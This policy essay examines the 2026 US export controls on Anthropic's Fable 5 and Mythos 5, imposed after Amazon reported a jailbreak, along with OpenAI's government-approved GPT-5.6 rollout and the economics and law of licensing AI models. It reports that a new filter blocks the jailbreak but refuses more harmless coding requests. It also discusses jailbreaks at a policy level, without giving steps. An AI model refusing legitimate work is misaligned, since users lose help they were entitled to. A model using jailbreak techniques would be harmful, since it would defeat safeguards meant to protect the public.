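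Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with any it found, to tell officials about malicious activity, and to help with standards for later models (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

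### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration reluctantly imposed the controls because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the weakness and refused to fix it. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico's reporting, quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". It also reports an official's claim that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings.

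The government's formal concern was diversion, the risk that the models would end up helping foreign military intelligence services. A source cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the controls.

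Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders normally need.

If these tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything Amazon had found. But officials may have worried that this weakness was a sign of a worse one. Anthropic thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. The suspicion about China, if correct, would also help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

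CAISI later tested Fable 5's original safeguards and an improved version. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This weakens the government's case, because Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that his department relied on CAISI to assess such risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call".

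The improved version includes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests from people writing and debugging ordinary software. By Anthropic's account, its customers face more refusals because it closed a gap that had given attackers nothing new.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave access to about 20 companies. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI proposed names and the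 government gave feedback.

OpenAI objected to making this permanent, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the company scheduled a public release for July 9.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
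| What the government did | Required an export license three days after release | Asked for a limited release beforehand |
| Who could use the model at first | No one | About 20 approved companies |
| Time until the public could use it | 19 days after the shutdown | 13 days after the limited release |
| What came before full access | New safeguards, CAISI tests and promises to the government | More CAISI tests and meetings |
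| Published standard for release | None | None |

### Was this a licensing system?

In his June 26 essay *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball argues that the executive order's voluntary program was really compulsory, and that no one knew what a company had to do to get permission. He thinks even the administration did not know which safety measures would satisfy it. He predicts that officials would keep refusing permission because, without a standard, they could not decide that a model was safe enough. GPT-5.6's release less than two weeks later shows that he was too pessimistic about this, but it doesn't show what standard officials had applied.

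Ball also doubts that the government could write a good standard quickly. He says a new head of CAISI who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic lost the job within days, and that CAISI's staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the spring. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had a model waiting for release, though he says the essay doesn't represent the company's views.

A White House official rejected this reading after OpenAI announced its release date. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies decide when to release their models.

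The official was wrong about Fable 5, because Anthropic needed an export license and faced criminal penalties without one. GPT-5.6 is a closer case, because OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models, so it had good reason to agree.

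The government's best defense is that it faced a real risk and had no better way to act quickly. Congress had given no agency the power to stop a dangerous release, and officials had already tried persuasion. Ball agrees that the security concerns were legitimate. Even Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

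However, the government could have used its power more narrowly. The export rule it cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, and Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products in China. Yet the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that officials could later publish a control that applies to every developer's models, once they know which technical features worry them.

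### A condition Anthropic couldn't check

The nationality rule shut down Fable 5 because it required an identity check that Anthropic couldn't perform. A user's internet address may show which country she is in, but not her citizenship. If 50 million foreigners had tried to use the model, even an automated check that stopped 99% of them would have let 500,000 through, and each could have been a violation.

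Identity checks worked much better for organizations. Mythos 5 returned first because officials could list the organizations allowed to use it, and the June 26 letter also covered their foreign employees. The government therefore trusted each employer to supervise its staff and no longer required a check on each person's nationality. This method can work for 20 companies, or perhaps a few thousand, but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

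The government stopped Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's warning and took 18 days to lift the restriction. A regulator needs to act fast if a danger is real, but also needs time to investigate. The delay was expensive. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up. If a model would earn $3 billion at a steady rate over six months, a 19-day shutdown would cost its developer about $310 million in sales, even if the government later found nothing wrong.

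Clearer rules might have shortened the dispute. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use, or was easy to discover. According to Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure. Officials could still have disagreed, but they would have had to say which score they disputed.

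### What licensing costs in other occupations

Economists have measured the costs of licensing mainly by comparing American states that license an occupation with states that don't. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared neighboring areas on opposite sides of state borders, where workers and customers are likely to be similar. They estimated that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

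Kleiner and Soltas, who estimated the 12% average loss to workers and consumers, compared occupations across all the states. They found that licensing raised wages by about 15% and reduced employment by about 29%. Customers valued licensed services more, but only enough to offset about 80% of the price increase.

The evidence that licensing improves quality is mixed. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) examined the dental records of 464 new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different rules for dentists. Recruits from strict states did not have healthier teeth, though strict rules raised dental prices by about 11%. Kleiner and three colleagues (2016) studied states that let nurse practitioners work more independently of doctors. Stricter limits on their independence raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16% but had no detectable effect on infant deaths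 or malpractice premiums.

Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2024) examined a website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-repair workers. They used differences in when the site displayed a worker's license to test whether seeing the license changed customers' choices. Customers responded more to prices and reviews than to licenses. In places with stricter licensing, customers paid more and had fewer workers to choose from, but were no more satisfied.

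Midwives are an exception. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. They estimated that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. A midwife's mistakes could be fatal, and patients often couldn't judge her training, so a minimum standard could do more good than it does for house painters.

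### An industry with a handful of companies

These studies are better evidence of an AI license's costs than of its benefits. Most of them measure what customers pay and what they get in return, but an AI license is mainly meant to protect people who aren't the developer's customers. If a license prevented an attack on a hospital, that benefit would not appear in the prices or reviews of the developer's chatbot.

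The number of companies also changes the costs. In a standard textbook model of a market with n equal companies, the gap between price and production cost is proportional to:

1 / (n + 1)

A license that drives away one plumber in a state with 500 reduces the number of plumbers by 0.2%. If six companies build frontier models, losing one to licensing reduces the number of developers by about 17%. The effect on AI prices could be smaller than this, because open-weight models also compete with frontier ones, or larger, if the lost company was the one that kept prices down.

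However, a license is less likely to drive out a large AI developer than a plumber. If the conditions cost $50 million a year to meet, they would take 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but a quarter of the budget of a newcomer that spends $200 million. The main harm may therefore be that some companies never enter the market, and these are hard to count.

Stephen Ryan (2012) found this pattern in the American cement industry, which is a better comparison than dentistry because a few large plants serve each region. A 1990 law tightened pollution rules and required large plants to hold operating permits. He estimated that the law made opening a new plant much more expensive and cost producers and customers a total of $810 million to $3.2 billion, not counting the benefits of cleaner air. Counting only existing plants' expenses would have missed most of the harm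 to customers and shown existing companies losing money, although they gained because fewer competitors entered.

Exempting small developers would reduce this cost, but licensing would then cover fewer developers. Economists measured the tradeoff for dentists, but no one can do the same for AI because there are too few frontier developers to compare licensed ones with unlicensed ones.

### Free speech and the need for a law

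American courts could also limit what an AI license requires. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how companies might challenge a law requiring approval before they train or release a model, and conclude that such a law could survive if Congress wrote it carefully. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on advanced AI, but he and Mark take the obstacles seriously.

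A developer could argue that software is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon requiring an export license. A federal district court agreed that the program was protected speech. The appeals court emphasized that people can read source code, the version programmers write, and did not extend the protection to the version that only computers read. The appeals court's ruling isn't binding precedent, so the question remains open.

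Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect a model's algorithms as speech, because researchers can read and discuss them, but not its weights. The text people create with a model is probably protected too, because they are using the model to express themselves. A license condition about guarding the weights would therefore be easier to defend than one about what a chatbot may say.

A law that required a license before release could count as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before anyone hears it. Courts almost always strike down outright bans of this kind, but Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient toward a licensing procedure with proper safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in 1965, when it rejected Maryland's system for censoring films. It required a censor to prove that a film was unprotected speech, delay it only briefly, and get a prompt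 court decision.

That burden of proof would be a problem for approval regulation, which requires the developer to show that its model is safe. If judges treated releasing a model as speech, a law might have to require the government to prove that the model is dangerous instead, as Anthropic's draft bill does. Congress would have more freedom if judges treated a model as a machine.

A ban on publishing dangerous research would be harder to defend than a license for releasing models. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A licensing office could probably require a developer to secure its weights, but might not be able to stop the developer's scientists from describing a new training method.

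Congress would also have to create the licensing power explicitly, because under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher worry that even if Congress grants that authority, agencies' ordinary procedures for making rules are too slow for AI.

The order against Anthropic shows why explicit authority matters. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department had often sent similar letters to companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China. But customers who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or code. According to Mayer Brown, the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that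 power.

The government could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model by training another one on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover compiled programs. On June 23, a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

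### Rules that could limit favoritism

Critics fear that the leading AI companies would capture a licensing office, so that it served them instead of the public. On North Carolina's dental board, for example, practicing dentists held six of the eight seats, and the board ordered people who weren't dentists to stop offering cheaper teeth whitening. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not exempt from antitrust law, because the state did not actively supervise it.

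An informal system can have the same problem. The companies that called the White House about Fable 5 may have been sincerely worried, but the public can't tell whether any of them stood to gain. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.

Published criteria would make favoritism easier to detect, because outsiders could check whether similar companies got similar treatment. Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can write good criteria for models yet, though criteria for a company's security would be easier to write. Some tests can stay secret even if the standard is public. For example, an examination board publishes the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. The executive order's classified benchmark would be less open to abuse if developers at least knew what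 score would trigger a review.

A deadline would do little to stop officials from blocking a model by never deciding, unless the law lets the developer go ahead when time runs out. Under that rule, though, an understaffed office will let some models through unexamined.

Deadlines can also make officials hurry. The FDA has had target dates for reviewing new drugs since 1992. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of their data. An AI office could reduce this pressure by starting its review during training, when a delay costs the developer less.

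An appeal would let someone outside the office correct its mistakes. It would have to be fast, since a model can lose much of its value in the months a court normally takes. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to justify the suspension to a judge within, say, ten days. In Anthropic's case, that deadline would have brought the evidence before a judge about a week before the government lifted the controls. The judge would need technical advisers and permission to see classified evidence.

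Finally, a sunset clause would end the licensing law on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it. This would give legislators a reason to check whether the law had worked, but experience with occupational licenses is discouraging. Many states have reviewed their licensing boards under sunset clauses since the 1970s, yet Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. One reason is that license holders lobby to keep their protection.

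An AI law could instead end each restriction when it stops being useful. Suppose a company needs a license to offer a model that can break into a certain kind of network. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the license mostly burdens companies that obey the law. The law could then require the licensing office to drop the restriction within 60 days unless it published evidence that the restriction still prevented harm. If open-weight models keep improving at their recent pace, some restrictions would last less than a year.
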